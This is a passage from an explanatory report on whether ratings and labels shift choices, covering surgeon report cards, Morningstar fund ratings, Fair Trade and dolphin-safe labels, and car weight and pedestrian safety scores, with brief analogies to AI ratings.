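Earlier studies were much more favourable. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths after bypass surgery fell significantly in New York once the state began publishing results. Peterson's team also found no sign that surgeons were avoiding sicker patients. Older New Yorkers did not become more likely to leave the state for surgery, and those who had a heart attack became more likely to get a bypass. Omoigui and colleagues (1996), however, found that high-risk patients made up a larger share of those going out of state.

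Dranove and colleagues found the same fall in deaths in their own data when they looked only at people who had bypass surgery. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point in the two states compared with the others. They argue that deaths fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people, since heart attack patients as a whole did no better.

There are two other reasons to doubt that report cards caused the whole fall in deaths. Cutler and colleagues cite Ghali's finding that deaths fell by a similar amount between 1990 and 1992 in Massachusetts, which had no report cards then. Hospitals in New York also began recording more illnesses, and Wang and colleagues report Green and Wintfeld's estimate that this accounted for 41% of the fall in risk-adjusted mortality. Recording more illnesses raises the expected number of deaths and so lowers the adjusted rate, whether hospitals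 are exaggerating or just keeping better records.

The later work on flagged hospitals and surgeons counts somewhat against Dranove's conclusion. If poorly rated hospitals were avoiding the sick, they should have lost high-risk patients, but Cutler and colleagues found that they lost only low-risk ones. In Pennsylvania, poorly rated surgeons lost about twice as many low-risk patients as high-risk ones. However, Cutler and colleagues measured risk from conditions hospitals report to the state, so they would have missed frailty that only the surgeon could see. They also compared New York hospitals with each other, so they couldn't detect selection that happened equally at all of them.

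Wang and colleagues object that past hospital spending is a poor measure of how ill someone is, because many people with serious heart disease have not recently been in hospital. The criticism is fair, but it would explain Dranove's result only if the measure had become less accurate in New York and Pennsylvania than elsewhere. The harm to sicker patients also remained when Dranove and colleagues compared those two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, though the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

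A more important limitation is that their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards. Surgeons can refuse a patient immediately, but training, new routines and the departure of weak surgeons take longer to reduce deaths. The long-run effect could therefore be better than the one they measured.

States could also show surgeons their results privately, since Kolstad's findings suggest that many would try to improve anyway. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) argues that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them. But one of the two studies it relies on, Dranove's, examined only public report cards, so that study can't show what private ones would do.

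Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, not just for those who have a particular operation. A hospital would then gain much less by refusing to operate on a heart attack patient, because if the patient died, the death would still count in its results.

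## Why do investors follow fund ratings that predict little?

Morningstar's star ratings influence where investors put billions of dollars, although the ratings are a poor guide to which mutual funds will do well. A mutual fund pools many people's money and pays a manager to invest it. Investors follow the stars because they are simple and easy to find, and because following them seems to be in the investor's own interest. A rating can have these advantages without being accurate, so how much it influences choices is a separate question from how well it predicts.

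### How a fund earns its stars

Morningstar, an American investment research firm, introduced the ratings in 1985. They run from one star to five and come entirely from a formula applied to past returns. As Morningstar (2023) explains, the formula starts with how much more a fund earned each month than a risk-free investment such as US Treasury bills. It then penalises funds whose returns vary a lot:

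risk-adjusted return = (average of (1 + r)^−2)^−6 − 1,

where r is the fund's return above the risk-free rate in each month. The power of −2 makes a bad month lower the score by more than an equally good month raises it. Suppose one fund beats the risk-free rate by 2% every month, while another is equally likely to be 4% below it, 2% above it or 8% above it. Both average 2%, but the formula treats the second fund as if it earned a steady 1.65%. Over a year, the steady fund scores 26.8% and the volatile one 21.7%.

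Morningstar then ranks each fund against others of the same type, such as funds that buy shares in large, fast-growing American companies. The top 10% get five stars, the next 22.5% four, the middle 35% three, the next 22.5% two and the bottom 10% one. For a fund at least ten years old, the overall rating is a weighted average of its ten-year (50%), five-year (30%) and three-year (20%) ratings. The latest three years fall within all three periods, so they account for roughly half the result (0.5 × 3/10 + 0.3 × 3/5 + 0.2 = 0.53).

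This fixed curve prevents the crowding at the top grade that affected crash tests and fridge labels. But it also gives five stars to a tenth of the funds in a group even when all of them did badly or differed only by luck.

### What a star is worth

Funds with good records attract money even without ratings, so researchers have to separate the effect of a star rating from the effect of the performance behind it. Del Guercio and Tkac (2001) did this for 3,388 American share funds between 1996 and 1999 by comparing the money each fund received after a rating with an estimate of what it would normally have attracted. A fund gets its first stars when it is three years old. Funds that started with five stars took in $26 million (53%) more than expected over the next six months.

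*Star Power* (2008), the published version of their study, covers more than 10,000 rating changes. Investors moved money into funds after upgrades and out after downgrades, some of it in the same month. They responded to the change in stars rather than to the change in underlying performance. A fund that only just enters the top 10% gains a fifth star even though it has hardly improved.

In Financial Planning's *Oh, Those Stars in Your Eyes*, Morningstar executive Don Phillips called the link between star ratings and money flowing into funds "more of a correlation than a causation". He suggested that the stars reflect what investors already look for. That could explain why highly rated funds attract money in general, but not why the money arrives when a fund's rating changes.

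Some of the effect probably comes from advertising, as with car safety awards, because fund companies promote their star ratings and have a financial incentive to do so. The research firm Flowspring estimated that a five-star rating brings in $229,000 in new fees on average, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *High Morningstar Rating Significantly Increases Fund Flows, Firm Finds* (2018). Flowspring put the value at about $28 million for one very large fund.

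### Stars against finance theory

Finance textbooks recommend judging a manager by alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to risk does not explain. In the simplest version, the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), the only risk that counts is the fund's exposure to the market as a whole:

alpha = fund's return above the risk-free rate − beta × market's return above the risk-free rate,

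where beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. If the market beats the risk-free rate by 10 points, a fund with a beta of 1.2 should beat it by 12 without any skill. If the fund beats it by 13, its alpha is one point.

Two well-known studies from 2016 concluded that investors choose funds roughly as the CAPM recommends. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, found a flaw in one of the tests behind this conclusion. They simulated investors who followed stars and raw returns without adjusting for the market. The test still indicated that these investors discounted market-driven returns by 64%, compared with 71% for real investors. The test failed because investors pay less attention to performance when the market moves sharply, which is also when market-driven returns differ most between funds.

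Ben-David and colleagues then compared the stars with other ways of ranking funds, using monthly data from 1997 to 2011. For each method, they compared the highest-ranked funds with the lowest-ranked, choosing as many top funds as had five stars and as many bottom funds as had one star.

| How funds are ranked | Top funds that gained money in a month | Bottom funds that gained money in a month | Gap in average monthly flow, as a share of fund size | Gap in average monthly flow, per fund |
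|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar stars | 67.3% | 16.8% | 2.68 points | $45.3 million |
| Raw past returns | 61.7% | 15.9% | 2.85 points | $34.7 million |
| CAPM alpha | 60.3% | 15.2% | 2.84 points | $33.2 million |
| Alpha from a four-factor model | 57.5% | 17.0% | 2.54 points | $27.1 million |

The stars did best at predicting which funds would gain investors' money and how many dollars. The stars did slightly worse than raw returns and the CAPM when flows were measured relative to fund size. Five-star funds were more than twice as large as the average fund, so the dollar figures overstate the stars' advantage.

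The journal version, by Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022), puts more emphasis on simple performance chasing as the best explanation of where money goes. Stars largely summarize past performance, so chasing performance and following stars overlap. *Why Do Mutual Fund Investors Do What They Do?* (Eller College of Management, 2021) reports that investors also chase past returns among index funds, which track a market and leave little room for a manager's skill.

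### A change of method in 2002

Until June 2002, Morningstar ranked American share funds against all other American share funds. A mediocre manager who bought small companies, for example, could earn five stars because small companies in general had done well. After the dot-com crash, managers of funds that bought large, fast-growing companies complained that they had lost stars for reasons outside their control. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations*, quote Phillips: "Two years ago, every growth fund looked wonderful. . . Now, none does." Morningstar then began ranking funds within nine styles, defined by the size of the companies they bought and whether those companies were cheap or fast-growing.

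In June 2002, 54% of funds got a different rating, compared with about 11% in a typical month. Most of these funds had not suddenly become better or worse, so the change works as a natural experiment, an event that alters one thing much as a researcher would.

Investors who wanted to find skilled managers and understood the old stars would have adjusted them for fund style before Morningstar did so in June 2002. Ben-David and colleagues found that between March and May, money instead followed the stars that funds had at the time, not the ones they were about to get. Once past returns were taken into account, the stars explained 4.2% of the monthly variation in flows before the change and 4.5% after it. Most of the variation therefore had other causes, but the stars' influence did not depend on how Morningstar calculated them.

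Ben-David and colleagues say that investors follow the stars "blindly". More generously, investors may have left the judgment to an expert and seen no need to check the method. Either way, the rater's choice of method strongly affected where they put their money. Before June 2002, funds in the style whose ratings had risen most attracted about 15% more money over the next year, relative to their size, than funds in the style whose ratings had fallen most. Afterwards this gap disappeared, although investors were still choosing funds in the same way.

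### Do the stars predict returns?

A fund's past return is a noisy measure of its manager's skill, so a good record can be a weak forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that differences in skill between managers have a standard deviation of one percentage point of annual return, and that luck adds a standard deviation of six points in any one year. Luck partly averages out over time, but skill would still explain only about 8% of the variation in average returns after three years (1 / (1 + 36/3)) and about 22% after ten. If a fund had beaten its rivals by three points a year for ten years, its expected annual lead afterwards would be only about 0.65 points. A ranking of AI models has the same weakness when the gaps between scores are mostly noise.

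Luck also moves funds back and forth across the cut-offs. In Ben-David and colleagues' data, about 40% of rating changes, apart from those in June 2002, reversed within two months.

Blake and Morey (2000) found that star ratings had some predictive power, especially for the lowest-rated funds. This makes sense if high fees are part of the reason those funds perform poorly, because fees, unlike luck, recur every year. An investor may therefore benefit more from avoiding one-star funds than from seeking out five-star ones.

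A popular rating can also look more accurate than it is, because investors' response to it raises share prices. When a fund gains stars and money flows in, its manager usually buys more of the shares it already owns. Ben-David and colleagues (2020) estimate that when such purchases add 1% to mutual funds' holdings of a company, its share price rises by about 0.6% that month and falls back over the next one to two years. Funds that hold those shares do well for a while, so the rating appears to have been right. *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability* finds that the 2002 change helped make a fund's past performance a weaker predictor of its later performance.

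Morningstar presents the stars as a "report card" on past returns and a useful starting point for research, not as a forecast. On its British website, it warns that they "shouldn't be considered buy or sell recommendations". This is a fair description of the formula, but many investors evidently treat the stars as recommendations. Ben-David and colleagues noticed that in May 2019 Morningstar's website advertised independent research alongside links to the "Best investments", which would have encouraged this.

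Morningstar's analyst ratings appear to have predicted fund performance better than its stars but influenced investors less. Morningstar added these ratings in 2011, basing them on analysts' judgment of factors such as a fund's managers and investment process. Cheng, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *What Should Investors Care About?*, found that the ratings identified funds that went on to outperform, mostly because of which funds the analysts chose to cover, but that small investors did not follow them. Morningstar's own research found that the analysts' ratings affected flows, but less than the stars did, according to Institutional Investor's *Funds Ebb and Flow at the Hands of Morningstar Analysts*. Both findings could be true if professional investors and advisers paid more attention to the analysts.

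### Globes for sustainability

In March 2016 Morningstar began rating more than 20,000 funds, holding over $8 trillion, on the sustainability of the companies they invested in. The worst 10% in each category got one globe and the best 10% got five. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman) found that the ratings caused outflows of more than $12 billion from one-globe funds and inflows of more than $24 billion to five-globe funds. Together these flows were less than 0.5% of the money in the rated funds, but they are large for a rating that revealed nothing new. Hartzmark and Sussman's slides note that Morningstar built the globes from public company scores and public lists of each fund's holdings. Few investors would have combined these themselves.

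In an experiment, Hartzmark and Sussman found that people expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns. They found no evidence that these funds did. Some investors may also have wanted a sustainable fund for its own sake, as some shoppers want goods with ethical labels. Because the flows may reflect both motives, it is hard to tell from them how much people will give up to benefit others.

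The effect does not seem to have lasted. *Sustainability or Performance Ratings and Managerial Incentives* found that fund managers bought more sustainable shares to improve their globe ratings, but that these purchases performed poorly. The globes then stopped affecting flows, and managers stopped trading to improve them.

### Why these ratings reach buyers

Morningstar's ratings meet all the conditions that the first section set out for changing a purchase. Investors see the ratings while choosing, because fund companies and investment websites display them next to the funds. At the end of 2017, Morningstar's ratings had 11.9 million individual investors, 255,000 financial advisers, and 285,000 employers and other sponsors of retirement plans as subscribers. The ratings are easy for anyone to understand, since five stars are better than three. Investors care about them because the money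 is their own, and Morningstar grades funds on a curve, which guarantees a visible difference between them. Switching is also easier than for most products, because there are thousands of funds and investors can often move money between them online, though taxes or fees can make this costly.

Bypass patients had much more at stake than fund investors, but few used their surgeons' ratings, perhaps because a cardiologist usually chose the surgeon. Whether people used a rating seems to have depended more on how easily they could act on it than on how useful it was.

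The globes shared most of the stars' advantages, so ease of use can't explain why only the stars kept their influence. The stars may have kept it because investors rarely see them proved wrong. Morningstar recalculates them every month from past returns, so a five-star fund that starts doing badly eventually loses its stars, and the funds with five stars always have good records. The globes did not depend on returns, so a fund could keep all five globes even when its investors could see its returns lagging.

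## Will buyers pay for ethical or environmental qualities they cannot check?

Some buyers will pay for such qualities, but usually not much. In the best field experiment, a Fair Trade label raised coffee sales by about 10%. When the price of two labelled coffees rose by a dollar, sales of one held up and sales of the other fell by 30%. Buyers can't taste whether a coffee farmer was well paid, just as they can't tell from using an AI system whether it is aligned. Products with ethical and environmental labels have still won large shares of a few markets, apparently because retailers or manufacturers chose them on their customers' behalf.

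### How a label replaces the shopper's own check

Any brand can claim at no cost that its coffee is fairly traded, even if it pays farmers nothing extra. An outside certifier makes the claim harder to fake. Fairtrade International sets the standards for the best-known ethical label, and an external auditor, FLOCERT, checks that everyone in the supply chain meets them, according to Fairtrade Deutschland's *Annual and Impact Report 2025/26*. The standards ban forced and child labour. Farmers who meet the standards get at least a guaranteed minimum price, and their cooperative decides how to spend an additional premium.

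Auditors cannot check some qualities after a product is made. Nobody can tell from a tin of tuna whether the crew killed dolphins to catch it, so observers sailed with the boats to verify the American "dolphin safe" label. *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) describes the rule Congress set in 1990, under which a crew that used dolphins to catch tuna even once lost the label for the whole trip's catch.

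Shoppers still have to trust the certifier, which may have a financial reason to be lenient. Switzerland's Fairtrade organisation earned 9.3 million Swiss francs in licence fees in 2025, about 0.9% of the sales reported in Fairtrade Max Havelaar's *Annual Report 2025*. It earns more when more products carry its mark, much as bond-rating agencies earn more by pleasing issuers. Using a separate auditor reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

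### Fair Trade coffee in 26 shops

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports two experiments in 26 shops of an American grocery chain. In the first, half the shops put a Fair Trade label on the bins of two coffees. The other half used a similar label that gave only the brand name, in case any new label would raise sales. After four weeks the shops swapped labels. In the second experiment, both coffees had Fair Trade labels in every shop, but half the shops charged a dollar more per pound and told customers that the higher price was "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!"

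| | French Roast | Cheaper blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales with the Fair Trade label, at the usual price | +8% | +13% |
| Change in sales when the labelled coffee cost $1 more | +2% | −30% |

Together, the two coffees sold about 10% more with the label (margin of error 3% to 19%). Sales of a single coffee in these shops normally change by about 4% for every 1% change in its price, so the label raised sales about as much as a price cut of 2.5%, or 30 cents a pound.

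Buyers of the two coffees responded very differently to the higher price. An extra dollar would normally cut sales of either coffee by roughly 30%. Sales of the blend fell by that much, as if it had no label. Sales of French Roast did not fall, and even a drop of about 12%, which is within the margin of error, would be much smaller than usual.

The blend's buyers may have been the shoppers who most wanted cheap coffee. Only one other coffee in the bins was as cheap. Its sales appeared to rise by 16% when the blend's price went up, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

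With both responses combined, a shop with typical sales volumes would sell 9% less of the two coffees by weight but take in almost the same amount of money.

These customers were probably more receptive than most. The chain is relatively expensive and supports organic farming and social causes. Hainmueller and colleagues found that 90% of the shoppers they surveyed there knew what the Fair Trade label meant. Two national surveys from 2006 and 2007 had found that only 39% and 23% of Americans recognised it.

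### Green, yellow and red fish

Shoppers responded to a graded label for seafood, but not as its designers would have hoped. Villas-Boas and Hallstein (2013), in *Are Consumers Color Blind?*, studied a chain of ten supermarkets in the San Francisco Bay Area. In May 2006, two of them began marking all their fresh seafood green ("best choice"), yellow ("proceed with caution") or red ("worst choice"), according to how much the fishing or farming harmed the environment. Over the summer, sales of yellow seafood fell by about a third compared with the other eight. Sales of green and red seafood did not detectably change.

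One explanation is that only the yellow labels told people something new. The Monterey Bay Aquarium had been handing out pocket guides to sustainable seafood since 1999, so people who still bought red-rated fish may have known about the harm and not cared. This would fit the findings on Chilean cereals, where warnings had a lasting effect only on products shoppers had misjudged.

Villas-Boas and Hallstein also suggest that the advice was confusing. A poster by the counter listed seafood low in mercury, and sales of yellow-labeled seafood fell mainly among products on that list. Customers who had considered these products a good choice now saw them labeled as ones to be careful about.

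Only two shops used the labels, so an unrelated change at either of them could have distorted the results. There is also weak evidence that total seafood sales fell by about 15%. If so, some customers responded to the labels by buying less seafood instead of switching to green-labeled products.

A later study of traffic-light labels was more encouraging. Fishingboating.world's *Sustainably caught seafood a win-win* reports that shoppers preferred better-rated seafood, but that the effect varied between products. For example, no salmon in the study was rated red, so the labels could not steer shoppers away from the worst salmon.

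### Dolphin-safe tuna

The dolphin-safe label spread across the American tuna market almost at once. In the late 1980s, news coverage of dolphins dying in tuna nets led to calls for a boycott, and television showed a video of the deaths. The three largest canners announced a dolphin-safe policy in April 1990 and the others quickly followed, so shoppers could not choose between labelled and unlabelled tuna.

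Teisl and colleagues had to compare tuna with other canned fish and meat instead, using supermarket sales from 1988 to 1995. They estimate that tuna's share of spending on these foods fell by 0.7 percentage points in the three months after the video's release. The label later raised it by 0.7–0.9 points. The label's effect took about 18 months to build up, perhaps because shoppers needed time to notice or believe it. Two earlier studies that covered only the first 30 months after the label's introduction had found no effect.

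Teisl and colleagues estimated that the dolphin-safe label was worth $6 million to $15 million a year to American tuna buyers in 1990 prices, or only 6 to 16 cents per household. The estimate excludes what people who don't buy tuna would pay to protect dolphins.

The estimate is also uncertain because news coverage of the canners' new policy might have brought some shoppers back to tuna even without a label on the tin. But crews had also begun catching smaller tuna that were less suitable for canning, which may have held sales down.

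The canners changed what they bought when they faced the threat of a boycott, and this modest gain in sales came afterwards.

### What people say they would pay

Surveys suggest a much larger market than sales do. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, about 16% more than the average price. More than half said they would pay an extra dollar. A few years later, Fair Trade coffee had only a little over 3% of the American retail coffee market. Customers in the 26 shops, who were unusually sympathetic, valued the label at about 30 cents a pound on average.

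People may exaggerate in surveys to seem generous, but low sales don't prove that they did. Many Americans did not recognise the label, and shoppers who would pay extra can't if their local shop doesn't stock the product.

In Germany, 41% of people say they look for fair trade when they buy food, according to Fairtrade Deutschland. Sales of Fairtrade products there reached a record €3.1 billion in 2025, but that is only about €37 a person. Spending falls short of stated interest partly because Fairtrade covers mostly tropical crops, so even a committed supporter will find no Fairtrade version of most groceries.

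### Organic food and the buyer's own health

Organic food sells far more than Fairtrade. FiBL's *Global organic market hits all-time high in 2024* (2026) puts worldwide organic retail sales at €145 billion. Germany accounts for €17 billion of that, more than five times Fairtrade's sales there. Shoppers can't check whether food is organic either, because they can't see which pesticides a farmer used.

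However, many people buy organic food because they think it is healthier. GreenMoney's *Organic Outpaces the Market*, an article aimed at investors, attributes the growth to interest in "food as medicine" and clean ingredients as well as sustainability, but does not measure how much each contributes. Sales figures alone can't separate these motives, and the same problem arose with sustainable funds.

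The gap between organic and Fairtrade sales is only weak evidence that people pay more to protect themselves than to help others, because organic labels also appear on milk, meat and vegetables, which Fairtrade mostly doesn't cover.

Organic food remains a minority choice even though it offers buyers a personal benefit. Its share of food sales is highest in Switzerland, at 12.3%. In Denmark, where the organic market is well established, shop sales of organic food peaked at about 600,000 tonnes around 2020 and fell to an estimated 524,000 tonnes in 2025 (Organic Denmark, 2026).

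### Too many labels, and doubts about what they achieve

A shopper who wants to buy responsibly may have to interpret many competing claims. Villas-Boas and Hallstein cite a United Nations estimate of more than 400 standards, certifications and labels for seafood. When the Australian consumer group CHOICE bought 35 seafood products for *How to buy seafood that’s actually sustainable*, it had to assess fishing methods, general sustainability claims, industry logos and independent certificates. With so many labels, a seller can pick one whose standard its product already meets.

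In a study of the UK market, James Brown found that virtually all canned tuna was labelled dolphin-safe, although nearly all of it was skipjack. Dolphin deaths were linked to yellowfin from the eastern tropical Pacific, which mostly went to the United States. The British label was accurate but saved few if any dolphins, and Brown suggests it may have been more a marketing ploy than a response to consumer pressure.

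The label seems to have mattered more in the Pacific, where it restricted how crews fished and didn't only advertise what they already did. Hicks and Schnier (2008), in *Eco-labeling and dolphin avoidance*, modelled where tuna boats went and found that crews trying to avoid dolphins had fewer options.

It is still hard to say how many dolphins the label saved, because laws, import bans and international quotas were also reducing deaths from tuna fishing. Teisl and colleagues report that the American fleet killed an average of more than 100,000 dolphins a year between 1960 and 1972. Deaths from tuna fishing fell to 25,000 in 1991 and later to fewer than 5,000 a year.

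The label also covered only harm to dolphins. Some crews avoid dolphins by setting nets around floating devices that attract tuna, and The Conversation's *Dolphin-friendly tuna* points out that these nets can catch other species at unsustainable rates.

Many studies have examined whether Fairtrade helps farmers, but not all of them are strong. Fairtrade International's *Annual Report 2025* cites an analysis of 122 studies as showing that Fairtrade has positive economic, social and environmental effects. Hainmueller and colleagues noted a decade earlier that studies comparing certified and uncertified farmers had not accounted for farmers choosing whether to join. If better-organised farmers are more likely to seek certification, they might have earned more than other farmers even without it, and adding more studies with the same weakness would not correct the problem.

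### How large the market has grown

Fairtrade's share varies greatly by country and product. The 2025 figures below come from Fairtrade Max Havelaar and The Brussels Times' *One in five bananas sold in Belgium now carries Fairtrade label* (2026).

| Product | Fairtrade share in Switzerland | Fairtrade share in Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 49% | 20.2% |
| Chocolate | just under 20% | 22.7% (bars) |
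| Coffee | just under 20% | 4.1% |

In Switzerland, Fairtrade also has an estimated 86% of cane sugar sales, more than four times its share of coffee sales. The gap probably comes from what shops stock, rather than from buyers caring more about sugar-cane growers than coffee growers. The Swiss supermarket chain Coop sells more than 1,500 Fairtrade products, and when a shop stocks only Fairtrade sugar, customers who have never thought about the label buy it too. Lidl is switching all its own-brand chocolate bars to Fairtrade standards in five countries.

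Supermarkets have had a similar influence on fish. In Britain, 63% of the wild-caught seafood on sale has a label from the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, according to WeAreAquaculture's *UK retailers report growth in certified seafood sales*. Sustainability Online's *Sustainable seafood sales rose last year in the UK, US* attributes the latest growth in certified sales to a greater supply of certified skipjack tuna, not to a change in what shoppers wanted.

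Far more fish comes from fisheries in the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) programme than reaches shoppers with the MSC label. The MSC's *Annual Report 2025-26 summary* reports that these fisheries, including some still working towards a certificate, account for 19.5% of the world's wild marine catch. Companies sold 1.5 million tonnes of labelled seafood, equal to about 2% of the world catch by weight. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a fillet weighs less than a whole fish, but much of the fish from these fisheries evidently reaches customers who never see the label.

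A retailer or manufacturer can more easily switch all its customers to a certified product at once when certification adds little to the cost. At the time of the coffee experiment, the Fair Trade premium was 20 cents a pound on coffee that sold for about $12, and American shops usually charged no more for certified coffee than for similar uncertified coffee. A well-known label also helps, such as Fairtrade's, which 92% of Swiss people recognise.

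Voluntary labels have reached half the market or more for some products when sellers could absorb the cost and make the choice for their customers. Labels do less well where prices are under pressure. Fairtrade's small share of the Belgian coffee market fell by 0.3 percentage points in 2025, which Fairtrade Belgium blames partly on the rising world price of coffee.

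## Will buyers pay for safety that protects other people?

Buyers will probably pay for safety that protects other people only when it costs them little. Even an accurate safety rating may not change what they choose if most of the danger is to strangers. Economists call harm to people other than the buyer an external harm. Cars offer the best evidence, because a heavy car protects its occupants while endangering the people it hits.

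### The arithmetic of external harm

Suppose a product causes $100 of expected harm per user each year, and the buyer bears $2 of it. A safe version would prevent all of the harm and costs $10 more a year. A fully informed buyer who cares only about their own interests would decline to pay $10 to avoid $2 of harm, even though the safe version would bring society a net gain of $90.

Better information can't fix this, because the buyer has made no mistake. An accurate rating could even reduce sales of the safe version, by giving buyers who wrongly believed that they bore 12% of the harm a reason to stop buying it.

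Liability law or contract terms can change the choice by shifting more of the harm onto the buyer. If the buyer's share rises to 15%, the safe version gives the buyer $15 of protection for $10, so even a selfish buyer will choose it.

Concern for other people can have the same effect:

value of the safe version to the buyer = s × H + a × (1 − s) × H,

where H is the total expected harm, s is the buyer's share, and a is how much the buyer cares about a dollar of harm to someone else compared with a dollar of harm to themselves. In the example this comes to 2 + 98a dollars, which exceeds $10 when a is above 0.082. A buyer who would give up a little over eight cents to spare a stranger a dollar of harm would therefore choose the safe version. If the safe version cost $50 more, the figure would be 49 cents.

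People may not pay more to prevent a larger harm, although the formula assumes they will. Shoppers were willing to pay about 30 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, perhaps partly to feel that they had helped. If so, they might have paid about the same however much the label achieved. If AI buyers behave the same way, a rating that revealed a huge harm to other people would influence them little more than one that revealed a small harm.

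### What heavy cars do to other people

In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) estimate that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%. Their 2011 working-paper version used police reports of crashes in eight American states and put the increase at 47%.

People who buy heavy vehicles might also drive more dangerously, which would make weight look deadlier than it is. The economists checked for this in three ways. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, their weight did not predict deaths, so drivers of heavy vehicles didn't seem prone to worse crashes. The result also held after they allowed for differences between makes and models. They then estimated the effect of weight from the number of people in the striking vehicle, since passengers add weight without changing the car, and got a similar result.

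Anderson and Auffhammer put the total external cost of crashes at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents a gallon on petrol. Much of the waste comes from people buying bigger vehicles to protect themselves from other people's bigger vehicles. The working paper compares these buyers to spectators at a stadium who all stand and see no better than if they had all stayed seated.

### What if ratings counted weight?

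Frontal crash ratings leave out a heavy car's advantage over a light one. Duong and Scott, who estimated that an IIHS award raises a model's sales by about 11%, also asked what would happen if ratings included that advantage.

They first used records of two-car collisions in Texas to compare the protection that weight gives with the protection that an award indicates. Each extra 1,000 pounds on the other vehicle raised the risk of a death in a car by 0.034 percentage points, and they assume that the same weight on one's own vehicle would lower it equally. An award lowered the risk by 0.018 points. They based this second figure on the crash-test results behind the award, which buyers seldom know, to separate the car's safety from its driver's habits. The average risk was 0.11%, so the award cut it by about 16%. (The paper's text says 160%, but its table of estimates implies 16%.)

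An extra 1,000 pounds therefore protected people almost as much as two awards would. If buyers responded to this protection as they respond to an award, then

extra demand per 1,000 pounds = 0.11 × (0.034 / 0.018) ≈ 0.21,

or roughly 20% more sales, on top of any existing preference for large cars.

The response could also reinforce itself, because as the average vehicle got heavier, a car of any given weight would become less safe by comparison and buyers would want still more weight. Duong and Scott estimate that buyers would add about seven pounds for every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle. In the long run, this would make the average vehicle nearly 300 pounds heavier.

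The estimated cost to people in other vehicles is $213 million a year, or about $14 for each new vehicle sold. Under other assumptions about how quickly people replace old vehicles, the estimate ranges from $174 million to $363 million. A more accurate rating would help each buyer choose a safer car but make the roads more dangerous for people in older, lighter ones.

The 20% estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from just below zero to about 44%. The calculation also assumes buyers don't already know that heavier cars protect them better, though Duong and Scott cite evidence that many already choose large cars for safety. Those buyers would respond less to the new rating.

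Even if the estimate is right, $213 million is tiny next to $136 billion, though the smaller figure counts only one year's new vehicles. Leaving weight out of the ratings avoids making the arms race worse but does little to stop it.

### Pedestrian scores in Europe

A rater could instead publish how much a product endangers other people alongside how well it protects the buyer. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has done this since 1997 by rating how well cars protect pedestrians. No study appears to have isolated the effect of these scores on sales, but carmakers' behaviour suggests they expected it to be small.

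*ANCAP holds firm* (Hassall, 2008) reported that 33 of the 34 cars tested in the past year had four or five stars out of five for protecting occupants. Two-thirds of them had only two stars out of four for protecting pedestrians. *Euro NCAP retains five-star scoring* (Carsales, 2008) notes that none had all four. The European Commission called the industry's response to pedestrian protection "very poor" and expected it to improve only when new legislation took effect.

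Carmakers would have had good reason to pursue pedestrian safety stars if those stars had increased sales. But the pedestrian tests may also have been harder to do well in, so we can't attribute the whole gap between the two scores to what buyers wanted.

In 2009 Euro NCAP replaced its separate stars with a single overall rating. Van Ratingen (2008), Euro NCAP's secretary general, wrote in *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* that a car would also need a minimum pedestrian score for each number of stars. Euro NCAP applied the planned rules to 60 cars that had five stars for adult protection under the old system.

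| Rules for | Minimum pedestrian score for five stars | Earlier five-star cars that would still get five |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 25% | 30% |
| 2010 | 40% | 7% |
| 2012 | 60% | 0% |

Other requirements were also getting stricter, so the pedestrian minimum doesn't account for the whole fall. But the minimum gave carmakers a new reason to protect pedestrians. A buyer who cares only about their own family and looks for five stars now gets a car that is safer for pedestrians too.

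After the first year, Euro NCAP (2010) reported "much more focus on pedestrian protection" among carmakers. Car Enthusiast's *NCAP bonanza for new cars* reports that in one round of tests, the Citroën C3 was the only one of eight cars to miss five stars, partly because it protected pedestrians poorly. The article also mentions new European regulations on pedestrian protection, so any improvement can't be attributed to the rating alone.

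A combined rating has a drawback for buyers, since two cars with the same stars may protect their occupants differently. Euro NCAP reduced this problem by also publishing the separate scores as percentages. Combining the scores also works only if the overall rating matters to buyers or advertisers. Honest John's *Have Euro NCAP ratings had their day?* (2024) reports a survey in which only 18% of new car buyers said they would check it.

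### A separate mark in the United States

American regulators have so far left pedestrian protection out of cars' star ratings. Deaths of people in passenger vehicles fell by 18% between 2001 and 2021, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51%, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). The agency decided to mark vehicles that score at least 60% in pedestrian tests with a checkmark on its website. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the change to model year 2027.

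A buyer who cares only about their own safety can ignore NHTSA's pass mark for pedestrian protection. NHTSA describes the mark as temporary and plans a comparative rating later. Consumer Reports (2026) criticised the agency's similar checkmarks for crash-avoidance technology, some of which protects pedestrians, and urged it to count that technology in its star ratings.

The pass mark may also do little to improve vehicles with the highest fronts. NHTSA had proposed giving vehicles with high bumpers no points for protecting lower legs, because its test leg gives misleading results on them. Honda objected that these vehicles could then hardly reach 60%, so carmakers would have no reason to improve them. The final scheme gives more weight to head injuries, but a vehicle with no lower-leg points would still need 80% of the remaining points to pass. Chilean makers of foods far above a warning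 limit had a similar problem.

### Which strangers do buyers have in mind?

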